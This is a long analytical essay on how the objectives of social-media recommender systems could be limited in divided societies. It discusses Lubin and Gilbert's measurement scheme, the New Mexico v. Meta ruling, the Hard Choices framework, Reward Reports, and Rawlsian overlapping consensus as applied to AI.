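To run the scheme, a company or regulator would take nine steps:

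1. Choose which harms to tackle first, by their urgency and by how ready the measures are.
2. Define the metrics, the size of effect that triggers action, and the subgroups to include.
3. Decide how many users a product needs before the rules apply.
4. Build the surveys or other measuring tools.
5. Appoint evaluators who are independent of the product's developers.
6. Set rules for reporting.
7. Track whether the company fixes the problems that evaluators find.
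8. Provide for escalation if it doesn't, or if the fix fails.
9. Provide a way to revise all of this, including the list of harms.

Lubin and Gilbert deliberately leave open who would be in charge. A company could adopt the scheme voluntarily, though they think the public health model suggests a government agency. They would have experts select the metrics, but also insist that the criteria reflect the will of "affected publics". These demands are compatible if the public chooses the harms and experts choose only the questionnaires. But the second step includes the trigger, and how much depression a society should tolerate for the sake of a popular product isn't a technical question. The steps also protect a minority only by measuring its members' health, and none of them gives those members a right to open a case.

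### The argument about a multiethnic society

The passage on disagreement is short and informal. It can be set out as seven claims, of which the third, fifth and seventh are conclusions:

1. Users disagree strongly about how and where to limit a recommender system.
2. In a multiethnic society, no single group has a monopoly on defining the legitimate limits.
3. So disagreement about the limits is not a flaw, and designers can build meaningful interventions only by engaging with it.
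4. Some disagreement is productive, meaning that it leaves the parties able to deal with one another, and some is unproductive, meaning that it destroys trust.
5. So a platform's task is to tell the two apart while its recommender system is running.
6. Metrics can capture how users relate to one another, and not only how satisfied each of them is.
7. So a platform can recommend content across groups in ways that demonstrably do not come at any group's expense.

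For the sixth claim, Lubin and Gilbert rely mainly on Jonathan Stray's work on recommender systems that reduce polarisation.

Lubin and Gilbert describe a situation in which no prior standard or consensus currently settles what a system should do, which philosophers might call normative indeterminacy. They do not say that specifying a platform's objective is impossible. They want policies that prepare platforms for "a future specification of objectives", and suggest that the next generation of recommender systems may have a more precise one. Gilbert's theory of hard choices, which concerns the politics of such decisions, appears only in the notes.

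### Who may set the limits, and who sets them first

Even if no group has a monopoly, a parliament in which every group has seats may still set limits for everyone, because it is not itself one of the groups. Lubin and Gilbert could readily accept this, since elsewhere they ask for limits to come from a predefined, democratic process. Their second claim is then an objection to rule by one group, including a company's executives, and not to limits set by a legitimate procedure.

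The procedure may still let the majority write the limits alone. A permanent minority is a group that loses every majority decision because votes follow a fixed identity. If such a group loses a vote on what the feed may promote, the majority has in effect set the limits by itself, even if the vote was fair. The paper's plural phrase "affected publics" suggests that several groups must accept a metric, but doesn't specify what happens when one refuses.

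The third claim is also not fully supported by the first two. People may disagree because some of them are mistaken, or because some want something nobody should grant, as many did in Myanmar. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people disagree partly because they know different things. Local activists and Facebook's designers, for example, knew different things about the stickers in Myanmar. This is a reason to hear every group, but it doesn't mean every demand should be met.

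Even on a platform that welcomes disagreement, somebody must choose the harms, questions, groups and triggers before the loop can run. Lubin and Gilbert concede this in a footnote, but write that uncertainty about the first settings calls for humility and does not justify delay. They are right that every arrangement has this problem, including an unlimited feed, and their ninth step at least allows for revision.

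But the first settings also affect what anyone can learn later. If evaluators leave a small sect off the list of groups to oversample, the surveys will include too few of its members to show any harm. The ninth step doesn't specify who can demand a revision. Letting any sizeable group insist on being added to the sample would answer much of this objection at modest cost.

### Telling productive from unproductive disagreement

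Suppose members of group B, the 20% minority on the invented platform, post videos of police beating them. Many people in group A are shocked. Some blame the police, and others blame group B for stirring up trouble. For a year, the two groups like each other less. Group A says the videos divided the country, while group B says they started an argument the country needed. A metric of how the groups relate would capture the fall in goodwill, but not who was right. People who are comfortable with an arrangement often find any challenge to it divisive, so a platform that penalised divisiveness could end up protecting the arrangement.

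A defender of the proposal could answer that evaluators needn't judge arguments. They could ask narrower questions, such as whether members of each group still feel safe speaking in public or would still do business with the other groups. An angry dispute that left those answers unchanged would count as productive. This is a considerable improvement, and it would have identified the feeds in Myanmar as destructive without anyone having to settle disputes about Burmese history. Someone would still have to choose the period over which to measure the effects, because a conflict that looks ruinous after one year may look worthwhile after ten.

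The seventh claim, that recommendations need not come at any group's expense, resembles a test economists use, under which a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. For the invented platform, it would require

> H_g(π) ≤ H_g(π₀) for each group g

where H_g is the exposure of group g to hostile posts, π₀ is the present ranking and π is the proposed one. Policy 3 passes, since it cuts exposure from 2% to 1% in group A and from 9% to 2% in group B. Now imagine a policy that achieved the same cut for group B but raised group A's exposure from 2% to 3%. It would fail, although many people would think it fair. As a strict rule, the test would protect minorities from sacrifice but also let a majority keep whatever advantage it started with.

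Lubin and Gilbert say only that such recommendations are possible, not that platforms must reject all others. Read that way, the claim is useful because it implies that platforms should look for changes like Policy 3 before asking any group to give something up, but it offers no guidance once no such changes remain.

### Are mental health and trust neutral measures?

Lubin and Gilbert start with mental health and trust because they consider both "apolitical". They argue that no political group could credibly deny that either is a public good. If they are right, a platform could begin limiting how it optimises its feed without first settling the disputes of a divided society.

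The case for the proposal is fairly good when it is applied to teenagers' mental health. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, which argues that social media does harm teenagers, cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 44% of American parents named it as the most negative influence on teenagers' mental health. People who doubt that social media is to blame still want fewer depressed teenagers. Whether it is to blame is more contested. The National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) describes teenagers' use of social media as one of the more widely cited explanations for the decline in their mental health. Randomised tests could help to settle the question, which is a reason to run them whichever side is right.

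Trust is a much less neutral measure. A Rohingya villager in 2017 who told a surveyor that most people could not be trusted would have been right. Accurate warnings about the army might have saved lives, but they would also have lowered trust further, so a platform required not to reduce trust would have had a reason to hide them. The same applies to trust in institutions, since losing faith in an army that is burning your village is not a sign of poor health. Even a depression questionnaire can mislead, because people who learn of a massacre ought to feel worse.

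The difficulty is that people weigh social trust against other goods, and this weighing is political, as the paper's own evidence shows. One author worked on experiments with Fellow Americans, a nonprofit that tests how digital messages affect people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the most persuasive messages came from health workers, especially nurses, who described how people's refusal to follow safety rules had made conditions in their hospitals worse. Those messages also tended to reduce social trust. Lubin and Gilbert thought the loss of trust was probably worth accepting, though later messages that celebrated people's successes persuaded viewers without the same loss. Plenty of Americans who opposed the pandemic rules would have disagreed that it was worth accepting.

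One reasonable reply is that the scheme measures whether a product change moved trust among otherwise similar users, not whether a group trusts other people enough, and reports the result separately for each group. A persecuted minority with low but stable trust would therefore trigger no response. If trust did fall, evaluators could investigate why before ordering a rollback, including whether people had come to believe something true or something false. Adding this investigation would make trust a warning sign instead of a target, which seems the most defensible use of it. But both the majority and the minority would have to accept the investigators, and measuring trust doesn't provide a way to find such people.

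Lubin and Gilbert seem to recognise this tension, since they write elsewhere in the paper that different subgroups may have "incommensurable notions" of what is good or harmful, and that any valid design must reflect this. That view is hard to reconcile with treating trust as a measure on which every group already agrees.

### From regulators to the courts

Lubin and Gilbert first looked to legislation. In *How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms* (2023), they recommended a bill in the US Senate on researchers' access to platform data and welcomed the EU's requirement that large platforms assess their risks. They warned, however, that access to data would reveal little if nobody had measured mental health, and that even widely accepted metrics would need a process of review.

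Two years later, litigation had become the main route. More than 40 state attorneys general had sued social media companies, and *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) set out a remedy that a judge could order if the plaintiffs won. Gilbert was not one of its ten authors, but they thanked him for feedback. The plan keeps the company-wide holdout and adds independent surveys of users of several platforms, because companies' own figures can differ greatly from users' experience. In one report, Facebook put bullying and harassment at 0.08% of content views, while 11% of 13-to-15-year-olds in a survey said that someone had bullied them within the past week.

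The new plan also corrects the 2023 proposal. Lubin and colleagues accept that ordinary health measures may be too insensitive for short product tests, so they would have companies track more immediate problems, such as bad experiences and lost sleep, and leave long-term health to the outside surveys. They still want to oversample users of colour and LGBTQ users, but they put extra emphasis on the heaviest users, such as the top 1% by time spent. The main text proposes no measure of social trust, which makes the plan easier to defend in court but leaves out the part of the 2023 proposal that dealt most directly with relations between ethnic groups. Lubin and colleagues also admit that a lawsuit centres on its parties and gives the public less chance to take part than lawmaking does.

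The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre where two of the co-authors work, has since promoted similar ideas. Its *Framework for Remedy* (November 2025) listed company-wide holdouts and user surveys among the measures a court could order. Its *Designing Technology Remedies* (May 2026) recommended the holdouts together with an independent monitor with the power to audit the company.

A New Mexico court considered some of these questions that same month. In March 2026 a jury had found that Meta misled the public about the safety of its products, and set penalties of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's claim that the company had created a public nuisance, a legal category that also covers polluting factories. Lubin, whom he admitted as an expert on remedies, testified that Meta's published enforcement reports measure its success against the problems it can detect,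 not against how common the problems are. A cap on detected hate speech in Myanmar would likewise have left out any hate speech that Meta failed to detect.

In August, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) held that Meta's platforms had substantially contributed to a public nuisance, and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. But the judge refused to order changes to the ranking algorithms. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational" and thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. In 2023, Lubin and Gilbert had hoped to avoid this obstacle by regulating the system's aggregate effects instead of anyone's speech. But the judge, who was ruling only on the state's requests,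 saw a limit on ranking as a limit on how a platform displays content.

He also refused to appoint a child safety monitor. He reasoned that a monitor at a factory measures known pollutants against satisfactory levels, whereas the state wanted a monitor who would also decide what to measure and what levels were satisfactory. Those decisions are the first two of the nine steps, and the state had asked him to hand them to an unelected official. Public health agencies do set such levels, but usually a legislature has given them the authority. The judge thought that legislators or the executive should act on features used across the industry, such as infinite scroll, partly because an order against Meta alone might push users to its competitors.

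Instead, he ordered mostly fixed rules for users under 18. Meta must limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, hide the number of likes by default, and stop most notifications at night and during school hours. It must also report on its compliance twice a year. The First Judicial District Court set no target for teenagers' health and required no holdout, so it may be impossible to tell whether the rules work. University boards, rather than Meta, will decide which outside researchers may study the platforms and how.

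In *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, Lubin (2026) welcomed the ruling for holding a platform responsible for its effects on the worst-affected users instead of the average one. According to data presented at the trial, the most active 1% of New Mexico's teenagers spent more than 30 hours a week, or about 130 hours a month, on Facebook and Instagram, so the cap would affect them but not most teenagers. It could also affect isolated teenagers who depend on the platforms for company. The judge found that social media helps marginalised people who may lack a safe community offline, but his order gives such users no way to ask for an exception.

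No large platform appears to have adopted the 2023 scheme voluntarily, and legislators have moved slowly. Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls* reports that a US Senate committee has advanced a bill to make platforms safer for children. Meta has said it will appeal the New Mexico order, which covers only children in that state (Education Week, 2026). Judge Biedscheid kept the option of appointing a monitor later if the parties keep returning to court over a specific requirement.

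## The Hard Choices framework and Reward Reports: revising a specification through dissent

Gilbert developed a more general version of the argument about disagreement before he and Lubin applied it to social platforms. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that standards such as "safe" are vague and that mathematics alone cannot make them precise. They conclude that developers should let people affected by a system challenge its specification for as long as it runs. With other colleagues, Gilbert designed the Reward Report, in which developers record what a system optimises, why, and how that has changed.

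The framework covers all kinds of AI systems. To apply it to a feed, suppose the invented platform is considering a cap on the share of posts that insult a religion. Most of group B, the 20% minority, belongs to a faith that few people in group A share. Many believers want a low cap. Comedians and secular users in group A want no cap. Some people who grew up in the faith and left it also oppose one, because they expect the software to bury their stories along with the insults.

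### A heap of sand

A heap of sand eventually stops being a heap if someone removes its grains one at a time, but nobody can say which grain made the difference. Insults are similar. A scholarly criticism of a scripture is not an insult and a slur against its readers is, but one could write a long series of posts between the two, each slightly ruder than the last. Philosophers have three main accounts of such cases, and Dobbe and colleagues pair each with a kind of feedback that its supporters tend to favour.

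| Account | The heap | Insults to a religion | Favoured feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | An exact number of grains makes a heap, but we don't know it | An exact boundary exists, and more evidence might reveal it | Preference learning: infer what people want from what they do |
| Ontic incomparabilism | No such number exists, even for someone who knows everything | There is no boundary to find | Refusal: reject the system as unsuitable |
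| Semantic indeterminism | Each community's use of the word sets the number | Each community draws its own line | Equitable outcomes: check that results are fair across groups |

An engineer inclined to epistemicism will treat the cap as a measurement problem and collect more data on what people click, hide and report. Dobbe and colleagues cite Mark Zuckerberg, who once bet that there was "a fundamental mathematical law underlying human social relationships". They object that behaviour may reveal little, and that watching people closely enough to learn more may invade their privacy. For example, if a believer scrolls past an insult without hiding or reporting it, the software learns almost nothing.

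Dobbe and colleagues connect ontic incomparabilism with value pluralism and with critics who compare facial recognition to plutonium. Refusal can stop a bad system, but they doubt that it can produce a fairer one by itself. If group B persuaded the platform not to use software to judge religious posts, the engagement ranking would keep promoting whatever drew replies.

On the semantic account, Persians and Romans could use different definitions of a heap without either being wrong. Engineers who think this way often look for bias between groups, for instance by testing whether the software misses the same share of insults to each religion. But to count the misses they need a definition of an insult, which is what the communities disagree about. Dobbe and colleagues complain that this approach leaves the decision for someone else to make later, citing the EU's 2021 draft AI law, which left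 some technical solutions to the provider's discretion.

The pairings describe habits of thought, and none of them follows from the philosophy. Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, thinks nobody can ever know where the boundary of a heap lies, which would make collecting more data pointless. A value pluralist might prefer a vote to a refusal. Still, it is sensible to conclude that each kind of feedback reveals something the others miss, so a developer who relies on only one will probably overlook somebody.

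### Parity, for one person and for many

The "hard choices" in the framework's name come from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017), she considers a diner who finds lemon sorbet neither tastier nor less tasty than apple pie. It might seem that the two must be equally tasty. But if someone adds whipped cream to the pie and improves it, the diner may still not prefer it to the sorbet. Chang's argument runs as follows, where A is the pie, A+ is the pie with cream, and B is the sorbet:

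1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, then anything better than A would also be better than B. By steps 2 and 3, A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.

So A is not better than B, worse than B or equal to it. Joseph Raz and others take such cases to show that some options can't be compared at all. Chang thinks they can, and that a fourth relation, which she calls parity, holds between them. Two options are on a par when they really differ in value but the difference favours neither. Tossing a coin is reasonable between equals, but she thinks a choice between careers on a par calls for commitment. The chooser can put her will behind some feature of an option, and this commitment then gives her a reason to choose it. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) quote this answer in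 an earlier paper also called *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*.

Dobbe and colleagues apply parity to decisions that involve many people. They acknowledge that this makes hard choices political, because the parties have different interests and unequal power. But disagreement between groups may be a different problem from a hard choice. Suppose one policy counts as better than another only if both groups prefer it. Group B prefers the cap and group A prefers no cap, so neither policy is better. Now add a quick appeal for authors whose posts the software has wrongly demoted. Both groups prefer the cap with appeals to the cap without them, but group A would still rather have no cap. All four steps of Chang's argument hold, so the two original policies aren't equally good either. Yet nobody in either group faces a hard choice, because they all know which policy they want.

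Someone who commits herself to philosophy over law binds only herself, but if group A commits the platform to free expression, it also binds group B, which made no such commitment. So a theory of how one person can choose rationally between options on a par doesn't give a majority the right to choose for a minority.

Chang also rejects the explanation of hard choices that Dobbe and colleagues seem to favour, which traces the difficulty to vagueness and normative indeterminacy (the lack of a settled standard). Chang argues that if it were indeterminate what someone should do, any arbitrary choice would be rational, and the choice would no longer be hard. In their 2020 paper, Dobbe and colleagues offered parity as a way to examine AI systems, without claiming that it was superior to other philosophical positions. That use is reasonable, but it means Chang's arguments give their framework little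 support.

### Four stages of a limit on religious insults

Dobbe and colleagues divide the development of a system into four activities, which developers repeat as they learn more. Each activity involves a dilemma that developers can't resolve with technical skill.

Sociotechnical specification means deciding what a system is for, whom it serves and who has a say. The dilemma is between inclusion and resolution. If the platform consults only the clergy of group B's religion, it may define an insult within weeks, but the clergy may count leaving the faith as an insult. If it also consults former believers, comedians, rival sects and group A's churches, they may never agree. Dobbe and colleagues suggest that developers settle in advance only those disagreements that would prevent the system from operating successfully, and leave the rest to the people affected. This advice suits a self-driving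 car better than a feed, because a feed can run smoothly with no limit on insults and the platform could postpone setting one forever.

In featurization, developers choose what information the model will have. They can leave out something important, which makes the model "underfeaturized", or include something they should have left out or represented differently, which makes it "misfeaturized". Software given only the text of a post can't distinguish a believer's joke about fasting from an outsider's taunt. It would have to infer each author's religion, but then the company would hold a list of people who had left a faith, which could endanger them if a government or an angry relative obtained it.

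In the optimization stage, engineers fit the model and test it. They have to verify that it meets its written requirements and validate that it behaves well in use, and a system can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the software must detect at least 90% of insults and wrongly flag no more than 5% of other posts. On a day with a million posts, 20,000 of them insults, it finds 18,000 insults and also flags 49,000 harmless posts. It has met both requirements, but 73% of the posts it demotes are harmless. If many of those are former believers' accounts of why they left, the system has unintentionally silenced those people.

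During integration, the system becomes part of people's lives, and the dilemma is between what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. People who dislike a system can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Dobbe and colleagues want both to remain possible. They note that the public's growing dependence on social media has made leaving harder, which makes voice more important. For example, a shopkeeper in group B who finds the feed insulting may find it hard to leave because all her customers are on the platform.

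For each stage, Dobbe and colleagues also name a virtue that developers should cultivate: solidarity, context discernment, stewardship and public accountability. Developers with these virtues would help, but they can do little for group B if their managers can overrule them, as managers at Facebook often did.

### Dissent as feedback

When a believer reports a post as an insult, the platform's software adds one to a count. But the platform usually gives a former believer no way to complain that the company's definition of an insult covers her own life story. Dobbe and colleagues call complaints like hers "dissent", which they define as deliberate feedback that lies outside the range of previous inputs and challenges the basis of agreement on the specification.

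Dobbe and colleagues take the idea from the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. She argues in her 2006 paper *The Epistemology of Democracy* that dissent is how a democracy finds out that a law is going wrong and needs amending or repealing. They quote her as saying that dissent is needed "not simply to keep the majority in check" but also so that decisions are made "in an experimental spirit". On this view, a majority that silences its critics also harms itself, because it loses its best source of information about its mistakes. The activists in Myanmar who warned Facebook were dissenters in this sense.

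This is a good argument for listening to minorities, but it protects them only as far as the majority wants to learn. Group A might understand that the feed insults group B and not mind. Dissent lets group B be heard but doesn't give it a veto. Dobbe and colleagues recognise the problem at the end of their paper and call for democratic structures with "the teeth" to respond to hazards, but they don't describe any.

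They do allow for a stronger outcome, in which developers should preserve the option of not designing the system if the parties reach no consensus and dissent persists. Not building facial recognition in a city that has never used it leaves everyone roughly where they were, but the option is ambiguous for a feed that is already running. If the platform doesn't build the insult detector, the engagement ranking stays in place and the opponents of the cap get what they wanted. If it also switches off the ranking, users get a chronological feed, which favours whoever posts most often. The parties would need to agree beforehand on what happens if they reach no consensus, and that may be as hard as agreeing on the cap.

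### What a Reward Report records

People can challenge a choice only if they know that someone made it. Gilbert and colleagues introduced Reward Reports to make such choices known, in their white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. The name comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which software learns by trial and error to increase a number called a reward. Most feeds don't work entirely this way, but a company that keeps adjusting its ranking in response to the results is doing something similar by hand, which the white paper calls "human-driven RL". The reports are meant for readers such as regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups, and the white paper envisages people using them to contest design choices in court.

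Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, provide a template with six parts:

1. **System details:** who runs the system, over what dates, and how to contact them.
2. **Optimization intent:** the system's goal, the metrics in its objective, other metrics that its overseers watch, and known ways in which it can fail.
3. **Institutional interface:** whose interests the system affects, whether it explains its decisions, and how people can contest them.
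4. **Implementation:** how engineers measure and weight each part of the objective, where the data come from, and what the system leaves out.
5. **Evaluation:** tests before launch, the standards the system must meet, and any unexpected behaviour since.
6. **System maintenance:** when the developers will revisit the report, what would make them do so sooner, and a log of every change with the reasons for it.

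Developers already publish "model cards", which describe a trained model at one moment. Gilbert and colleagues call a Reward Report a living document because its authors keep revisiting it, and they regard the log of changes as its main difference from other documentation. They say an update should come early if, for example, a metric crosses a safety threshold or a defined group of stakeholders uses its power to demand an audit. Defining that group would settle who can demand a revision, which Lubin and Gilbert's ninth step leaves open.

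For the cap on insults, the platform might list as an oversight metric the share of former believers' posts that the software demotes. It could promise to reopen the definition if that share passed 10%, or if an association of former believers asked it to. A year later, anyone could check whether it had kept the promise.

The description needs updating mainly because people change their behaviour in response to the system. Gilbert and colleagues call this exogenous feedback, and they think designers can never fully predict it. In Myanmar, publishers learned what Facebook's payments rewarded and wrote more of it. A description written at launch can't include how users will respond if the platform caps insults. Some will switch to coded words, and others will report ordinary criticism as an insult to get it demoted.

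### The BlenderBot example, and whether any platform has used one

Gilbert and colleagues tried the template on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to retrain on its users' votes. The researchers wrote the report with help from Meta's team, but it isn't an official Meta document. They found several gaps. Meta had said it would retrain the model but not how often. Users had no direct way to contest what the chatbot did, apart from voting down a message or writing on the project's code page. The researchers also noted that some of the metrics for success "remain indeterminate".

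Identical votes can hide different reasons. When users disliked a reply, 79% of paid raters shown the same reply disliked it too. But for a smaller version of the model, raters were far more likely than users to call such replies off topic, while users were more likely to call them rude. Meta's software also classified some users as adversarial and left their feedback out of the training data. Meta had good reason to do this, since people enjoy teaching chatbots to be offensive. But dissent is by definition unlike earlier feedback, so a filter for troublemakers may well remove dissenters too. A platform that invited challenges to its cap on insults would face organised campaigns from both sides, and someone would have to decide which of them were sincere.

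Neither of the 2022 publications mentions a social platform that uses Reward Reports. The project's website, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, also presents them as a proposal and lists no platform that has adopted one. Besides BlenderBot, the researchers wrote examples for a game-playing program, a traffic-control project and MovieLens, a film recommendation site. X's release of its ranking weights provides some of the information that a Reward Report would contain, but a full report would also explain why the company chose those weights and identify who could demand a change.

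Even widespread adoption of Reward Reports would achieve little by itself. Facebook's staff had documented the effects of its ranking long before Haugen made their work public. A Reward Report would have helped the Rohingya only if the company had been required to publish it and someone outside the company had the power to act on it.

### Could the system learn the limit instead?

The idea that a specification is never final is older than AI safety. In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued that planners in plural societies face "wicked problems". They wrote that social problems are never solved, and that "at best they are only re-solved". Wicked problems have no definitive formulation, because each way of stating one suggests a particular solution. If the problem on the invented platform is rude posts, the solution is a filter. If it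 is a ranking that rewards angry replies, the solution is to give replies less weight. If group B fears its neighbours for reasons unrelated to the feed, neither will help much. Planners can't first agree on the problem and then look for a solution, since the disagreement is largely about what the problem is.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist also at Berkeley, offers a way to work with an unfinished specification. Dobbe and colleagues quote the three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction, because a correction is evidence that it was wrong. The platform would start with a wide range of estimates of how much insults matter to people and narrow the range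 as it learned, so it wouldn't have to fix a cap in advance.

Part of the disagreement over the cap comes from ignorance, and for that part Russell's approach is better than a committee's guess. Software could learn which words believers find wounding and which they use affectionately among themselves, and adjust as the words changed. Its designers would have to choose carefully what it learned from, since people often reply to posts that clash with their own values.

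But suppose the system has learned everyone's preferences perfectly. Of every 100 users, the 80 in group A would each lose 1 unit of satisfaction from the cap, and the 20 in group B would each gain 3. The total falls by 20, so the system rejects the cap. If one unit for a member of group B is instead worth 1.5 units for a member of group A, group B gains 90, group A loses 80, and the system adopts the cap. Behaviour can reveal how much a person cares about insults compared with other things in their own life, but by itself it can't establish how much one person's satisfaction is worth relative to another's. Economists have argued for most of a century about whether anything can. So even if the system knew everyone's preferences, someone would still have to choose how to weigh one group against the other.

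Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, compare a machine's objective to a contract. Nobody can write an employment contract that covers everything an employer might ask, but contracts work anyway because courts, customs and common sense fill the gaps. They argue that designers will likewise always leave something out of an objective, and that the remedy is to connect the machine to institutions that can supply what is missing. Dobbe and colleagues describe the argument in their 2020 paper as an extension of this one.

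The analogy explains why an incomplete objective needn't be a disaster, but it works less well for a minority that never agreed to the contract. A court filling a gap in a contract usually asks what the parties would have intended. Groups A and B had no shared intention about insults, and if they distrust each other, they may not trust the same court.

### Who convenes, and when does the talking stop?

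Dobbe and colleagues write that deliberation should be the goal of AI safety, not just the means to it. But the feed keeps running under its present ranking while people deliberate, so whoever benefits from that ranking has a reason to prolong the discussion. Rittel and Webber had already observed that wicked problems have no stopping rule, and that planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

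The philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams (2009), in *Conflict*, suggests a more modest goal, which is an outcome that each party can live with. In many conflicts, he argues, the parties will never agree on what is just, and insisting that they do will ruin the chance of a settlement. He thinks this applies especially to conflicts between ethnic groups with a long history of violence, where each side has plausible claims that can't all be satisfied. He also suggests that people are more willing to compromise if they feel heard. If he is right, dissent can be useful even when it changes nobody's mind. But a company could exploit this by holding hearings to calm people down and then doing as it pleased.

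Reward Reports provide part of an answer, since each has to include a date for the next review. The platform could also set a deadline for the decision itself. It could adopt an interim cap by June, let it expire after a year unless the parties renew it, and reopen it sooner if a trigger is met. Losing an argument is easier to bear when the decision is temporary, though it is still a loss for anyone whose posts disappear in the meantime. The deadline can't be left to the deliberation, so somebody must have the authority to impose it.

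The framework has a more serious gap. Dobbe and colleagues write that bringing the parties together can't be left to developers alone, but they don't identify who else should do it. Whoever does it has a great deal of power. If the company invites the senior clergy to speak for group B, it may never hear from former believers, women, or a small sect that the clergy consider heretical. A Reward Report that gives a "defined stakeholder group" the right to an audit has the same problem, because whoever writes the report decides which groups to define. Allowing any group that collects enough signatures to demand a hearing would reduce this power, but it would not help people who are afraid to sign.

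### Does disagreement show that there is no answer?

The framework's claim about indeterminacy also needs more support. Dobbe and colleagues define normative indeterminacy as a lack of prior standards or forms of consensus, and a dispute like the one over the cap may be enough to establish that. But they also contrast indeterminacy with uncertainty, which a machine could reduce by learning. This contrast suggests a stronger claim, that there is no right answer to learn. Disagreement alone can't establish the stronger claim, since people once disagreed about the cause of cholera even though there was a right answer. Moral questions may be different, but showing that takes an argument. Listing three theories of vagueness doesn't provide one, because under one of them, epistemicism, every vague standard has an exact boundary.

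Prior standards can exist even when the public lacks consensus. Long before social media, most countries had laws that restricted or protected insults to religion. These laws conflict between countries, but within a single country they may settle many questions about acceptable limits.

The practical advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim that there is no right limit on insults. Someone who believes there is one should still want to hear from dissenters, because whoever set the present limit may have got it wrong. This weaker argument is also more likely to persuade the people concerned. A devout believer may think scripture settles what counts as an insult, and a committed secularist may think the right to free expression does. Both would reject a procedure based on the idea that there is no right answer, but they could accept one based on the company's fallibility.

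## Limits taken from law: the Oversight Board and the EU Digital Services Act

The believer and the secularist who disagree about insults to religion live under the same laws, which neither of them wrote alone. So perhaps the limits on a feed should come from law rather than from any group of users. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up in 2020, has tried this by judging the company's decisions about individual posts against international human rights law. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also sets limits through law, requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks from how they rank posts.

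### Common rules for different reasons

The philosopher John Rawls made the best-known case for common standards of this kind. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he argued that people in a democracy will always hold conflicting religious and moral views, and that only the oppressive use of state power could maintain agreement on one. He later called this disagreement "reasonable pluralism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, the idea is that it results from the normal working of human reason, not just from prejudice or self-interest.

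Rawls hoped that these people could still reach an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks support the same political principles for their own reasons. A believer might defend religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, and a secularist because people should run their own lives. Rawls distinguished this from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while it suits each side. Suppose group B on the invented platform grew from 20% of users to 60%. A truce over insults would probably collapse because group B could now get its way without one, but a consensus could survive because group B's members would still think the rule was right.

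Rawls was writing about the main institutions of a constitutional democracy, and he admitted that an overlapping consensus is often plainly impossible until people's beliefs change. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, extended the idea to AI systems. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not persuade everyone else of it by evidence and reason alone.
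2. Building a powerful AI system on that theory would therefore impose it on people who reasonably reject it.
3. So designers should look for principles that people can accept from different starting points.
4. Human rights are a promising candidate, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have each found their own grounds for them.

Gabriel also considers letting each society apply its own principles of justice. He thinks this can work only up to a point, partly because an oppressive practice can have widespread local support, as the army's campaign did in Myanmar.

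He has doubts about human rights too. Rights not to be harmed have wide support, but they only rule out certain acts and don't help a designer choose among the rest. Rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support. Words such as "fairness" may also be placeholders that hide disagreement, and he concludes that talk of a global consensus on AI may be premature. On the invented platform, a right to physical safety would forbid the feed from promoting calls to attack group B, but it wouldn't determine whether group B's exposure to other hostile posts should be 5% or 2%.

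Another of Rawls's ideas, which Gabriel also discusses, helps a little more. People choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Someone with a one-in-five chance of belonging to group B would have a reason to reject Policy 1, which exposes that group to the most hostility. But people behind the veil could still disagree about how much engagement to give up, so the veil removes their bias without setting a threshold.

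*Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* raises the same difficulty for Rawls. It argues that free reasoning leads people to disagree about most political questions as well as religious ones, so what they agree on is narrow and abstract.

### When rights conflict

Human rights also conflict with one another, and courts read them differently. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights protects free expression and also requires states to prohibit incitement to hatred. In 2011 the committee that interprets the treaty advised that it does not allow bans on disrespect for a religion unless the speech amounts to incitement. But in 2018 the European Court of Human Rights, applying a different treaty, upheld Austria's conviction of a woman who had suggested that Muhammad was a paedophile. The Court gave weight to religious peace, whereas an American court would almost certainly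 have protected her speech.

A defender of human rights law can reply that it need not produce one answer everywhere. None of these three bodies would let a state jail a scholar for criticising scripture, and none would protect someone urging a mob outside a mosque to burn it down. In cases between these extremes, the law requires whoever restricts speech to give reasons, which a court can later reject. This is an advantage over a company's private judgement. But most disputes about feeds are in-between cases, so their outcomes depend heavily on who interprets the law.

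### Who sits on the Oversight Board, and what binds Meta

The Oversight Board does some of that interpreting for Facebook and Instagram. Meta chose the four original co-chairs, who then helped it pick the other initial members. The first 20 members included former judges, journalists and a former prime minister of Denmark. Members now select their successors, and the trustees of a Meta-funded trust formally appoint them. The trustees can't remove members for how they decide cases. This gives members some independence, but neither users nor any ethnic or religious group elects them.

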